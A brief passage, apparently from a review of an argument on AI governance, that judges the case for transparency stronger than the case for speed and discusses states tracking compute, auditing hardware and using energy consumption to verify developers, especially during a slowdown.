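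Her case for transparency is more persuasive than her case for speed. She proposes that states track compute, audit hardware and use energy consumption to verify what developers are doing. Monitors could also do all of this during a slowdown, when they would have more time to interpret the results.
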